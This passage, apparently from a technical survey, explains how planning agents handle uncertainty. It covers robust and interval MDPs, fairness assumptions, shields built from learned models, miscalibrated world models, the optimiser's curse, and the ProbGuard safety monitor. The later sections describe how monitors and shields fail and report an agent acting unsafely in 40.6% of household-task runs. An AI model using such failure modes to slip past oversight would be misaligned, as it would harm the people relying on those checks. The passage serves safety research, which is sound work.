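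Earlier work on chance outcomes also assumed that an action's effects on different facts are independent, which would be a serious mistake for "move". The file leaves the old folder with probability 0.990 and arrives in the new one with probability 0.989. If these were independent, the file would leave without arriving about 1.1% of the time, 11 times the true loss rate. Deng and Juba drop this assumption in *Stochastic Safe Action Model Learning* (2026). Their algorithm learns the probability of each complete set of effects, and the amount of data it needs stays manageable (polynomial) as long as each action has only a few such sets, as "move" does with three. In a workshop version, Deng and Juba (2023) allow an action only in states where the learned model is guaranteed to be accurate. But with chance outcomes, no number of runs without a loss can prove that a loss is impossible, so an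 agent that learned about "move" this way could limit how often it loses files but couldn't guarantee that it would never lose one.

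## How do chance and ignorance enter each kind of model?

Neither an outcome set nor a single probability distribution shows whether an action has several possible outcomes because of chance or because the modeller doesn't know which one to expect. The difference matters when an agent acts more than once. Retrying can overcome bad luck but not a permanent fault, and a fault that all the files share carries a very different risk from one that affects each file independently. Robust MDPs separate chance from ignorance by giving each action a set of possible distributions.

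### Sticking latches and wrong keys

Suppose an agent has to open a locked door, and its model gives "turn the key" the outcome set {open, shut}. The modeller may have listed both outcomes because the latch sticks at random, so that even the right key works only three times in ten. Or the modeller may have listed both because nobody knows whether this is the right key. In that case, if the latch is sound, turning the key has the same outcome every time, either "open" or "shut".

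The planner finds the same strong-cyclic plan in both cases, which is to turn the key until the door opens. If the latch is the problem, the chance that the door is still shut after 20 tries is less than 0.1%. If the key is wrong, the agent keeps trying forever. The plan relies on fairness, which applies only to outcomes that can occur. A door with a sticking latch has a positive probability of opening on every try, but with an unknown key, the door "can" open only in the sense that the modeller hasn't ruled it out. The same kind of mistake made the file agent retry forever when the disk was full.

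An agent that tracked the two explanations separately could learn from its failures. Suppose the key is equally likely to be right or wrong, and the right key works three times in ten. After ten failures, the probability that the key is wrong is 1/(1 + 0.7^10), or about 97%, so the agent should look for another key. A policy that depends only on the door's state can't respond to these failures, because they leave that state unchanged.

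### Stating which actions are fair

Planning researchers use two formal versions of fairness, and *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains* (Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin, 2020) shows that they aren't interchangeable. *Stochastic fairness* means that every outcome has some fixed probability above zero, even if nobody knows what it is. *State-action fairness*, which is defined without probabilities, means that if the agent takes an action infinitely often in the same state, each of the action's outcomes also occurs infinitely often.

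If the goal is just to reach certain states, a plan with finite memory that works under state-action fairness also works when outcomes are random, and vice versa. The two assumptions can differ when the goal concerns the order of events. Aminof and colleagues use an example with three states in a row and a single action, which leads from either end to the middle and from the middle to either end. An agent that cycles forever through left, middle, right, middle takes both exits from the middle infinitely often, so its run is state-action fair. But it always visits the right end between two visits to the left end. If the outcomes were random, it would eventually return to the left end without visiting the right end first, with probability 1.

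The file agent could run into this with a connection that alternates between working and failing. Both outcomes keep recurring, but an upload that needs two successes in a row never finishes. A planner might try to simplify the goal by adding "first part done" to the state. Fairness would then require that a success sometimes follows a success, a stronger assumption than the original. Aminof and colleagues found that several published algorithms meant to work under state-action fairness are correct only under stochastic fairness.

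Neither version holds for a wrong key, so a modeller needs a way to state which actions are fair. In FOND+, a planning method from Rodriguez and colleagues, the user lists assumptions of the form A/B, meaning that the actions in A are fair as long as the actions in B occur only finitely often. If B is empty, the actions in A are always fair. Any action without such an assumption counts as *adversarial*, so the plan must work even if the least helpful outcome occurs every time. With no assumptions, the solutions are exactly the strong plans, and if every action is always fair, they are the strong-cyclic plans. The condition B is useful for tasks such as freeing disk space, where deleting old files will eventually free enough, provided that the agent doesn't keep adding new ones.

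Rodriguez and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has four states and two actions. We can think of the first action as connecting to one of two servers, and the second as an upload that either reaches the goal or sends the agent back to the start. The agent's only possible policy is to connect, upload and repeat. They check this policy under eight sets of assumptions, and it works under three, all of which make the upload unconditionally fair. Whether connecting is fair makes no difference, because an upload can succeed from either server. It isn't enough for uploads to be fair only if the agent eventually stops connecting, because every failed upload forces it to connect again.

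So a modeller who wants to use this plan has to justify fairness only for uploads. The assumption is reasonable if uploads fail because the network is busy, but not if the password might be wrong.

Treating an action as adversarial is cautious but can be too pessimistic. Suppose an agent has three keys and knows that one of them fits a door whose latch works properly. If the model treats trying a key as adversarial, all three keys might fail forever, so the planner finds no plan. A better model includes the identity of the right key in the state but hides it from the agent. Trying each key once is then a strong plan, which opens the door within three tries. This model involves no chance, and the agent is uncertain only about the starting state.

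### Independent faults and shared faults

A probability distribution can hide the same difference, as with the missing folder that ruined a whole batch of files. Suppose a model gives "move" a 1% chance of losing a file. Each move might have its own 1% chance of hitting a glitch, or there might be a 1% chance that the command is broken on this computer and loses every file. For a job of 1,000 files, the two cases compare as follows.

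| | Independent faults | Shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing the first file | 1% | 1% |
| Average number of files lost | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of losing at least one file | 99.996% | 1% |
| Chance of losing all 1,000 files | 10^-2000 | 1% |
| Chance of losing the second file if the first survived | 1% | 0% |
| Chance of losing the second file if the first was lost | 1% | 100% |

An MDP that gives every move the same probabilities can represent only independent faults, so it understates the risk of losing every file if the fault is shared. This is dangerous for an agent that relies on backups. If it makes three copies of a file and each has a 1% chance of being corrupt, the chance that all three are corrupt is one in a million if the faults are independent, but one in 100 if a broken copying command causes them all.

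If the fault is shared, the agent can first move one disposable file to find out whether the command works. If the faults are independent and the agent already knows their rate, it learns nothing from this test. An agent that assumes independence therefore has no reason to run a test that could have removed the whole risk.

Most real ignorance is less extreme than this. Suppose the loss rate is either 0 or 2%, with equal probability, so the average is again 1%. The chance of losing at least one of ten files is then 9.1%, and using the average rate gives 9.6%. For 1,000 files, the chance is 50%, but using the average rate gives 99.996%. Replacing an uncertain rate with its average can therefore cause a large error in a long job, even though it causes little error in a short one.

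### Sets of distributions

In a robust MDP, the set of distributions for an action represents ignorance, and each distribution in it represents chance. Suilen and colleagues describe this as a game against an opponent called *nature*. The agent picks an action, nature picks a distribution from the action's set, and chance then picks the next state from that distribution. If V(s) is the total reward that the agent can guarantee on average from state s, and R(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a, then

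V(s) = max over actions a of { R(s, a) + min over P in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ P(s′) × V(s′) }.

The sum averages over chance, and the minimum takes the worst case over ignorance. The probability of failure has a similar equation, with the roles of max and min reversed and no rewards:

risk(s) = min over actions a of { max over P in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ P(s′) × risk(s′) },

where the risk in a failure state is 1.

In an interval MDP, each probability lies between a lower and an upper limit, and a planner can find the worst distribution without trying every one. It first gives each outcome its lower limit. It then distributes the remaining probability, starting with the worst outcome and raising each to its upper limit before moving to the next.

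For example, suppose a move loses the file with probability 0.0005 to 0.002, leaves it unchanged with probability 0.005 to 0.020, and relocates it with probability 0.980 to 0.995. The lower limits add up to 0.9855, which leaves 0.0145 to assign. In the worst case, 0.0015 of this goes to loss, the worst outcome, which brings it to its upper limit. The other 0.013 goes to "unchanged", because an unchanged file may still be lost on the next try. The worst distribution is therefore 0.002 lost, 0.018 unchanged and 0.980 relocated. If the agent retries until every file has been relocated or lost, the chance of losing at least one of 1,000 files is about 87%. Assigning the remainder to the best outcome first gives about 40%. The true risk is between these figures if the intervals are correct.

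Ordinary MDPs and outcome sets are the two extremes of this model. If every set contains a single distribution, the minimum has nothing to choose from, and the equation is the usual one for an MDP. At the other extreme, the set contains every distribution over the listed outcomes. Nature can then put all the probability on the worst outcome, so the average becomes a worst case:

V(s) = max over actions a of { R(s, a) + min over s′ in F(a, s) of V(s′) }.

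This is planning with outcome sets against an adversary, as for a strong plan. Fairness is an intermediate assumption. If every listed outcome always has at least some minimum probability p_min above zero, a strong-cyclic plan reaches its goal with probability 1, however the probabilities vary. If the minimum is zero, a helpful outcome might never occur. Suilen and colleagues define interval MDPs so that every possible outcome has a lower probability limit above zero, which makes the MDPs easier to solve. A key that might be wrong doesn't fit this definition, because its probability of opening the door could be zero.

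*Robust Markov Decision Processes: An Introduction using Convex Optimization and Game Theory* (Grand-Clément, 2026) traces models of this kind back to 1973. In 2000, Givan, Leach and Dean studied the interval version under the name "bounded-parameter MDPs". In 2007, Trevizan, Cozman and de Barros proposed a model with *set-valued transitions*, which assigns probabilities to sets of outcomes. For example, a connection might hold with probability 0.99, in which case the file arrives. With probability 0.01 it drops, and the file ends up in the old folder, in a temporary folder or nowhere. The modeller doesn't have to say how likely each of those three is. The worst-case risk of losing a file is 1%, because the whole 0.01 could belong to the outcome where it ends up nowhere.

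### What 10,000 clean trials allow an agent to claim

Suppose an agent has tried 10,000 moves without losing a file. By the rule of three, it can say with 95% confidence that the loss rate is between 0 and 0.0003. The worst-case risk for a job of 1,000 files is then

1 − (1 − 0.0003)^1000 ≈ 26%.

The 26% is the largest risk consistent with the interval, not an estimate of the actual risk. The rate could be zero, in which case the agent will never lose a file. The 95% is the reliability of the method that produced the interval. An agent that instead used the observed rate as its probability would calculate a risk of zero. One that started by treating all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and averaged over those that remain plausible, would get about 9%.

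If a user limits the risk of losing any file to 1%, the agent can make up to 33 quick moves based on the interval, but any number based on the observed rate.

More data narrows the interval but doesn't remove chance. After 100,000 trials without a loss, the worst-case risk for 1,000 files falls to about 3%. But if the agent had seen 1,000 losses in a million trials, it would know that the rate is between about 0.00094 and 0.00106, and that the risk is between 61% and 65%. Almost all the remaining uncertainty is chance, so the agent would gain little from further trials and should use "copy, verify, delete" instead. With a single number for the risk, the agent couldn't tell whether it needs more data or a different action.

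### The cost of independent worst cases

The equation for V(s) takes the worst distribution for each state and action separately. This is called *rectangularity* because the possible combinations form a product of separate sets, just as a rectangle is the product of two intervals. It lets a planner solve one small problem at a time. But if two probabilities depend on the same unknown fact, it allows combinations that can't occur.

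Suppose a network switch favours one of two links, and the agent doesn't know which. A transfer fails with probability 1% on the favoured link and 10% on the other. If the agent sends one file over each link, the chance of losing at least one is 1 − 0.99 × 0.90 = 10.9%, whichever link the switch favours. A rectangular model assumes 10% for both, which gives 19%. The higher figure is still a valid upper bound, since a larger set of distributions can't lower the worst-case probability. But it could lead the agent to reject a plan that meets the user's limit.

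A rectangular model can also make learning look useless. Suppose an agent must open a door once a day for 1,000 days, with a single attempt each day. It has two keys, and exactly one of them fits. What it can guarantee depends on how much of this the model preserves:

- If nature can choose separately for each key, both keys may fail every day, so the agent can't guarantee that the door ever opens.
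- If exactly one key works each day, but nature can change which one before the agent chooses, the agent should pick a key at random. The door then opens on 500 days on average.
- If the same key works every day, the agent can try one key on the first day and afterwards use whichever is right. The door then opens on at least 999 days.

The first model is *(s, a)-rectangular*, meaning that the sets are independent across states and actions. The second is *s-rectangular*, meaning that the sets are independent across states but may link the actions within a state. In an s-rectangular model, it also matters whether nature sees the agent's action before choosing from the set. Suilen and colleagues give an example where the agent can guarantee an average reward of 75 if nature doesn't see the action, but only 55 if it does.

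To get the third result, the agent has to remember which key worked. Grand-Clément uses a similar example to prove that the best policy in a robust MDP may have to depend on the history as well as on the current state. In an ordinary MDP with a discounted reward, the current state is enough.

Keeping track of such shared facts can take a lot of computation. Grand-Clément shows that without rectangularity, it is NP-hard even to decide whether the worst-case reward of a fixed policy is below a given number. A fast method for this would also solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks whether some round trip visits every point of a network exactly once. With rectangular sets that are convex, as intervals are, a planner can calculate the worst case in polynomial time.

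If the modeller can list a few possibilities, a *multi-environment MDP* may be practical. It consists of several complete MDPs with the same states and actions, one of which is true throughout. The two keys would need two environments. A planner can treat the choice of environment as a hidden part of the state, so this is a special case of a partially observable MDP. According to Suilen and colleagues, if there are two environments, a planner can decide in polynomial time whether an agent can reach its goal with probability 1. If the number of environments is unlimited, the problem is PSPACE-complete, so an efficient general method is unlikely.

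Another compromise, which Grand-Clément also describes, is a model called "lightning does not strike twice", in which the probabilities may depart from their usual values at most k times in a run. Suppose the usual loss rate is 0.0001 per move, but a few moves might have a rate of 0.01. If all 1,000 moves in a run could have the higher rate, the worst-case risk of loss would be 99.996%. If at most five could, the worst-case risk would be about 14%, compared with 9.5% if none do. To solve the model, the planner adds a count of past departures to the state, so the agent has to know when one has occurred. Grand-Clément points out that this may be unrealistic, since an agent normally sees only the outcome and not the distribution it was drawn from.

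### Learning about components separately

If a system has many parts, an agent needs a huge amount of data to learn an interval for the probability of each combined outcome. A network of ten machines, each either working or failed, has 1,024 states, so a model with one action has about a million transition probabilities. To be 95% confident in all the intervals at once, the agent must divide the 5% chance of error among them, which makes each interval wider.

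In *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs*, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2025) reduce the number of samples needed by learning about each part of a system separately. In one of their examples, a machine's chance of failing depends only on its own state and those of the machines connected to it. If each machine is connected to two others, there are eight combinations of these states, so the ten machines need only 80 failure probabilities. They report that this approach can require orders of magnitude fewer samples than learning about the whole system at once.

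The difficulty lies in combining the intervals again. Suppose one machine fails with probability 0.2 to 0.6 and another, independently, with probability 0.1 to 0.3. The simplest method multiplies the limits to get an interval for each of the four combined outcomes:

- both fail: 0.02 to 0.18
- only the first fails: 0.14 to 0.54
- only the second fails: 0.04 to 0.24
- neither fails: 0.28 to 0.72

These intervals allow the probabilities 0.18, 0.14, 0.24 and 0.44, which add up to 1. The second machine would then fail with probability 0.18 + 0.24 = 0.42, but its upper limit is 0.3. A planner that uses only the combined intervals would therefore be too pessimistic about this machine.

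Schnitzer and colleagues prove that the true worst case occurs at a combination of extreme distributions, one for each part. A planner could check every combination, but there may be exponentially many. Their faster method adds four linear inequalities for each product of two probabilities. These exclude many of the impossible distributions, including the one above, and the planner can solve the resulting problem by linear programming. Some impossible distributions may remain, so the result can be too cautious, but never too optimistic for the model.

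The method assumes that the machines fail independently of one another, given their current state. If a power cut can stop all ten machines at once, none of the distributions in the model includes it, however wide the intervals are. The modeller would have to add the power supply to the state.

### Shields for learned models

A shield that tolerates some risk needs probabilities, which the agent usually has to estimate. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues sample each action in each state and calculate a Clopper–Pearson interval for every probability. They then build a shield that keeps the agent safe under every model within the intervals. The real risk stays below the user's limit if the intervals contain the true probabilities, and the experiments use intervals that do so with 95% confidence.

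Their shield does this with a running risk budget. Before each action, the agent chooses a budget for each possible next state. The shield allows the action if the average of these budgets, under the worst distribution in the set, is no more than the current budget. A failure state always has a budget of 1, since the failure has already happened.

With the files, suppose the limit is 1% and the worst-case loss rate is 0.0003. If a quick move succeeds, the largest budget that the agent can have left is

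(0.01 − 0.0003)/0.9997 ≈ 0.0097.

After 33 successful moves, about 0.00015 is left. This is too little for another quick move, so the agent has to use "copy, verify, delete" for the remaining files.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shield on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs and a Pacman game. They compared it with a shield that treats the observed frequencies as exact. Depending on the run, the agents had between 10 and 20,000 samples of each action in each state. With small and moderate samples, the shield based on observed frequencies often failed to keep the risk within the limit. The robust shield met the limit throughout, except on one version of Pacman, where the smallest samples gave intervals so wide that no shield could meet it. The robust shield was cautious at first and earned lower rewards, but as the samples grew, its rewards approached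 those of a shield built from the true probabilities.

Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes, which is too few to confirm that a risk is low. Even if all 15 were safe, that would be consistent with a failure rate of 18%. So the experiments are better evidence that the simpler shield fails than that the robust one works, and the main evidence for the robust shield is the proof.

This approach needs data from a simulator or from earlier runs. Brorholt considers an agent that must collect data while it acts and knows only which outcomes are possible. The shield can then be *robust*, using the worst probabilities in each interval, or *optimistic*, using the best. For example, if an action's risk is between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a robust shield blocks the action and an optimistic one allows it.

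A robust shield can prevent the agent from learning. The intervals separate chance from ignorance, but the shield ignores that distinction because it uses only the upper limit. It blocks both an action whose risk is between 10% and 30% and one whose risk is between 29% and 30%, although a few more trials might show that the first is safe. If the agent never tries that action, its interval never narrows. Brorholt therefore lets the agent ignore the shield on 5% of its steps and pick any action at random. The agent learns more this way, but it isn't fully protected while it learns.

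The default version in Brorholt's experiments also gives up the statistical guarantee in return for narrower intervals. It uses *linearly updating intervals*, a method from 2022 work by Suilen and others on robust anytime learning, in which the agent keeps refining its intervals and can calculate a robust policy at any time. As long as the data agree with the current interval, each limit becomes a weighted average of its old value and the observed frequency. Suppose the interval for the probability of failure starts at 0.01 to 0.99, with a weight equal to ten trials. After ten failures in 100 trials, it becomes 0.092 to 0.181, while the Clopper–Pearson interval is 0.049 to 0.176.

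These intervals narrow in proportion to 1/n, but the random error in an observed frequency shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. With 1,000 failures in 10,000 trials, the interval would be about 0.1 percentage points wide, but the typical error in the frequency is 0.3 points, so the true rate would usually lie outside the interval. The estimates still converge to the true probabilities, but at any given time a shield based on them may underestimate the risk.

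Brorholt tested this version in five simulated environments, with 100 runs of each. The shield allowed actions with a risk of at most 5% over the next 100 steps. If there were none, it allowed actions close to the safest available. In four of the environments, the final policies were unsafe in 0% to 4.5% of episodes. In one of these four, which rewards the agent for visiting checkpoints near a gravity well, the agent was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes without a shield and about 4% with the shield.

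In the fifth environment, an aircraft had to avoid another plane, and the final policies were unsafe in 8.3% of episodes. The agent found an imperfect route early on and gathered most of its data there. The intervals for that route became narrow, so it looked safer than routes the agent had hardly tried. The robust shield therefore kept the agent on it. An optimistic shield would have let the agent explore the alternatives.

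Safety also depended on the shield's horizon, the number of steps it looked ahead. In another environment, the agent had to choose between a safe road and a riskier but more rewarding one, each 100 steps long. With a horizon of 75 steps or fewer, the agent took the risky road and was unsafe in 40.1% of episodes. With a horizon of 100 steps, it took the safe road.

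## How does a miscalibrated learned model undermine a statement about safety?

A learned model can pass a calibration test and still badly underestimate the risk of the plan that an agent chooses. The test averages over the situations in the data, but the plan may stay in the riskiest of them or lead somewhere the data doesn't cover. An agent that looks for the safest plan also tends to find one whose risk the model underestimates. Over many steps, small errors can add up until the simulation no longer resembles anything that would really happen.

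### Errors that cancel out

A calibrated model can contain errors that cancel out, as with the moves between disks. Suppose a model gives every state a 1% chance of failure per step, which is right on average because half of the states have a 0% chance and the other half have a 2% chance. A plan that spends 100 steps in the second half fails with probability 87%, but the agent calculates 63%. It calculates the same probability for a 100-step plan that stays in the first half and can't fail.

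In *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019) acknowledge that a calibrated model can be useless if it gives every transition the same average probability. A good model must also be *sharp*, with probabilities as close to 0 or 1 as possible. They argue that calibration matters more than sharpness for planning, and prove that a calibrated model gives the correct value for a policy. But this value is an average over the states the policy visits, so the model has to be calibrated over those states and not just over the training data. The average can also be correct when the chance of at least one failure is wrong, as in the earlier example, where the loss rate was either 0 or 2%.

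*Recalibration* holds back part of the data, compares the model's probabilities with what happened, and trains a small second model to correct the probabilities. For example, if only 70% of outcomes fall within the model's 90% ranges, the correction widens the ranges.

Malik and colleagues tested this on sales records for the 100 best-selling items of a supermarket chain in Ecuador. Each day, an agent simulated the next five days to decide how much perishable stock to order, and it lost a point for every unit wasted or out of stock. Recalibration increased waste from 3,148 units to 7,466, but it cut shortages from 17,358 to 9,327. The total fell by 18%, though the paper's text gives 14%. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the recalibrated agent needed about half as many samples as the previous best method.

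These experiments measured reward, not how often anything dangerous happened. Recalibration can correct a model that is overconfident in general, but it can't fix the example above, because the correction depends only on the model's predicted probability. Two states that both have a predicted probability of 1% will still have the same probability as each other afterwards.

### Choosing the plan that looks safest

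Suppose an agent has 100 plans, each of which fails 2% of the time, and tests each one 500 times in a perfectly accurate simulator. A plan fails ten times on average, but the one with the fewest failures typically fails only three times. The agent chooses that plan and reports a risk of 0.6%. If the user's limit is 1%, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one plan appears to meet it, although none does.

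An ordinary 95% confidence interval doesn't solve this, because with three failures in 500 tests its upper limit is about 1.5%, still below the true 2%. If the limits have to hold for all 100 plans at once, the upper limit rises to about 2.8%. Alternatively, the agent could test the chosen plan another 500 times, which would reveal about ten failures. But this works only because the simulator is accurate. If the error is in a learned model, more simulations in that model will repeat it.

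This bias is known as the *optimiser's curse*. According to Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, if N plans are equally good and the errors in their scores are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best-looking plan appears better than it is by about

σ√(2 ln N).

In the example, σ is about 0.63 percentage points, so the formula gives 1.9 points. The actual gap is about 1.4 points. The bias grows slowly with the number of plans. Considering 10,000 plans instead of 100 increases it by 41%, whereas doubling σ doubles it.

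Jia and colleagues studied planners that use a learned model to predict what a robot's camera will see. The planner tries thousands of action sequences and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to a picture of the goal. On Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, they applied the planner's score to both real and predicted results. A success scored better than a failure 94% of the time on real results but only 54% of the time on predictions, barely better than chance. When the planner used the model to choose among recorded demonstrations, the robot solved at most 87 of 168 new tasks. It solved 127 when it followed the average of the most relevant demonstrations instead.

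More search can help when the model is good enough but the planner hasn't found the right actions. In PushT, where the robot pushes a T-shaped block into position, the planner failed on 20 of 64 development tasks. In 17 of those failures, the model scored a known solution above all 900 recorded candidates, so the problem was the search rather than the model. A search four times larger improved real results only in environments where most failures were of this kind.

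Other evidence on search is mixed. In a simulated maze, *CriticJEPA* (2026) found that up to 90 rounds of optimisation improved the model's score but did little for the real result. But in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), every planner overestimated its reward by about the same amount, and adding a more powerful optimiser to random sampling didn't make this noticeably worse. Part of the overestimate arose because the researchers deliberately trained the model's estimate of future reward to be optimistic.

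Accuracy on held-out data may not reveal the problem. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) examines planners that use a reward function learned from human preferences, which can mislead a planner in the same way as a model of outcomes. One such function, for a task with a drawer, was 88% accurate on held-out data, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true rewards on the planner's own proposals. Another, for a hopping robot, had a correlation of only 0.08 on the labelled data but 0.66 on the planner's proposals. Researchers therefore have to test a model on the plans that the planner produces to find out whether it is accurate enough for planning.

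*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the real environment ranks them the other way round. The paper proves that almost any imperfect model is exploitable if the set of policies is large enough. An agent can avoid a weaker form of the problem, but only if it doesn't plan too far ahead.

### States that are missing from the data

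Suppose a company moves files only at night, when hardly anyone has a file open. Its logs cover 10,000 moves, of which just ten involved open files. If moving an open file loses it 1% of the time, there is a 90% chance that none of those ten was lost. A model trained on the logs may then assign almost no risk to every move. Averaged over the logged moves, the error is about one in 100,000, so a calibration test would hardly register it. But if an agent uses the model to plan 1,000 moves of open files during the day, it will almost certainly lose at least one.

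A common safeguard is to train several models, called an *ensemble*, and treat disagreement between them as a warning. The models may disagree about situations missing from their training data, but they may also all make the same mistake, and then there is no disagreement to serve as a warning.

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a model on 1,500 drives of a simulated car, then added a slippery area where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The model had not been trained on this area, yet the disagreement within its ensemble was about the same inside it as outside. A safety filter that relied on disagreement let the car hit an obstacle. A second filter, which checked whether the model's safety estimates were consistent with one another, also failed, because the estimates were consistent but wrong.

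Their own filter compares each prediction with what the car's camera shows next. When the errors grow, it uses a conformal method to widen the margin within which it assumes the worst outcome. In the slippery area, the errors rose sharply and the filter steered the car away in time.

They also tested the filter on a simulated robot arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When they disrupted the model's timing or delayed its observations, their filter had the highest success rate. The ensemble-based filter had fewer failures, but it often made the robot stall.

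In 480 runs with a real robot arm, the task was to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The researchers replayed recorded throws and counted how many failures each filter prevented. When the model received delayed images, the best alternative prevented half as many failures as the new filter.

Cao and Bansal state that their method gives no formal safety guarantee. It is also reactive, because the filter becomes more cautious only after the model makes visible errors. The car's model made several such errors before the car reached the obstacle. An agent that moves an open file may lose the file before its model makes any visible error.

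### Errors that build up

When an agent simulates several steps, each prediction starts from the previous one. An early mistake can therefore put the simulation in a state that would never occur, where the model's next prediction may be even worse. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of 163 works, describes a robot that approaches a hidden obstacle. If the robot's model loses track of the obstacle, it predicts a clear path, and the planner may choose it.

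The errors can also compound. Suppose each step of a simulation adds a millimetre of error to a robot's position, always in the same direction. After 50 steps, the total error is 5 centimetres. If the robot's movements also enlarge any existing error by 10% per step, the total is about 1.2 metres.

Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, tested how well language models predict the board in Diplomacy, a game in which seven players write their orders in secret and then carry them out at the same time. Predictions of the units on the board were scored out of 100. When OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol was given all the players' orders, it scored 96 at the fifth step if each prediction started from the real board, and 83 if it had to build on its own earlier predictions. When it was given only one player's orders, it scored 87 from the real board and 54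 from its own predictions.

They then tested whether plans made inside a model would work in the real game. The agent and its six opponents all used DipNet, a program trained to imitate human players. The agent succeeded if it finished ten phases of the game with at least as many supply centres (the territories that players compete for) as it started with. It first played inside the language model. The researchers then replayed its orders in the game's rules engine, where the opponents could respond to the real board. The table shows the results from 500 starting positions. Qwen3-8B is a smaller model they trained on records of human games.

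| Model | Other players' orders | Success inside the model | Success when replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Sol | Unknown | 83.6% | 39.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Unknown | 82.8% | 42.2% |
| GPT-6-Sol | Known | 41.0% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Known | 55.6% | 50.6% |

The drop from 83.6% to 39.8% has two causes. The same agent succeeded 65.0% of the time when it played directly in the engine, where it could respond to the board just as it could inside the model. The model's overestimate of success therefore accounts for about 19 percentage points. The rest of the drop comes from replaying orders that the agent had written for boards that never occurred. Both causes count against a claim that a fixed plan has an 84% chance of success.

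The overestimate nearly disappeared when the model knew the other players' orders. For GPT-6-Sol, this may be partly a coincidence, because a game also counted as a failure if the model produced an impossible board. A real agent usually doesn't know what others will do. Ni and colleagues suggest planning for a range of actions the others might take instead of a single prediction.

Ni and colleagues also found the optimiser's curse. When the agent chose among up to 32 sets of orders without knowing the other players' orders, its predicted gain rose with the number of options but its real gain didn't. When it knew the others' orders, having more options helped, and with ten options it did nearly as well as an agent that used the real engine to choose.

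An agent can sometimes avoid the build-up of errors by predicting the final result directly. Ni and colleagues tested this by having models predict whether a price on Polymarket, a prediction market, would rise, fall or stay the same over 24 hours. With all traders' orders known, the two models they had trained on market data were right about 64% of the time when they predicted the whole day at once, and 60% to 61% when they went hour by hour. GPT-6-Luna, which had not been trained on market data, did much worse with the direct method (36%) than hour by hour (57%) because it predicted no change too often.

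### Agents that predict their own failures

An agent can also skip the simulation and directly estimate its chance of completing a task. Without special training, such estimates tend to be far too high. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) measured the *calibration error*, which is the average gap between stated confidence and actual success when predictions are grouped by confidence. The calibration error of an agent's stated confidence was 0.656 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, and 0.454 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The tests used older models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o.

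They then trained a simple statistical model to predict success from 48 features of each run, such as how the probabilities of the agent's words changed from step to step. This reduced the calibration error to 0.031 and 0.102. But on Humanity's Last Exam, the chance that a successful run had a higher estimated probability of success than a failed one rose only from 61% to 64%. On GPQA, it rose from 59% to 71%.

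Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, instead trained the agent itself. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, played ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. After choosing each action, it stated its confidence c that the whole attempt would succeed. Once the result was known, most versions of the training included a reward of

1 − (c − Y)²,

where Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The best strategy under this rule is to state the true probability. If that is 0.2, for example, the average reward is 0.84 for stating 0.2 but only 0.75 for stating 0.5.

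The calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version. Much of this drop came from learning how rarely the agent succeeds. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, but the untrained agent's average confidence was 47.5%. A constant confidence of 5.7% would have had a calibration error close to zero, but it would have been useless for telling successful attempts from failed ones.

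To check for this, Hathidara separated recognising hard tasks from recognising a failing attempt. After training, the agent's confidence in the first three steps was more informative because the agent had learned which tasks it was likely to fail. Of the 10% of these steps where it was most confident, 56% to 66% belonged to successful attempts, up from 49%. The overall success rate was about 20%. When the agent tried the same task several times, its confidence was no better than before at showing which attempts would succeed. In a second game, TextWorld, its confidence became slightly better at this at the start of an attempt.

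This kind of confidence can help a user decide which tasks to give an agent, but it is less useful for stopping an attempt that has started to go wrong. A statement such as "this attempt has a 90% chance of success" may be correct on average for such tasks but wrong for the attempt in progress.

### ProbGuard's warnings and its guarantee

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that uses a learned model to predict when an agent is about to do something unsafe. The monitor describes each situation with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. Counting how often each combination of facts follows another in recorded runs gives a Markov chain of the agent and its surroundings together. The monitor uses this chain to calculate the probability that the agent will stay safe, and steps in when the probability falls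 below a threshold.

In tests with a driving simulator, the monitor gave a warning before every violation in seven scenarios. The researchers also ran it on safe drives to count false alarms.

| Minimum probability of staying safe | Average warning time, by scenario | Safe drives with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 to 15.84 seconds | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 to 23.02 seconds | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 to 38.66 seconds | 100% |

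Only the first setting seems practical. It gave at least six seconds' warning in four scenarios but less than one second in the other three, which is probably too late to help. The longest warnings came from a setting that raised an alarm on every safe drive.

ProbGuard was more clearly useful for household tasks, where the agent was the older language model GPT-4o-mini. Without the monitor, the agent behaved unsafely in 40.6% of runs and completed 59.4% of its tasks. When the monitor warned the agent and let it reconsider, unsafe behaviour fell to 14.1% and task completion to 47.7%. Unsafe behaviour therefore fell by about two thirds and completion by a fifth. Stopping runs at random would have reduced both by the same proportion, so the warnings were informative.

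These results don't show that the probabilities are accurate. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues learned each model from only 30 runs, which they say is well below what a formal guarantee requires. Their target is an error of at most 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, which takes 185 to 1,016 runs for the probability that the monitor uses. The lower number comes from Hoeffding's inequality for estimating a single probability. With 30 runs, the same inequality allows an error of up to about 25 points.

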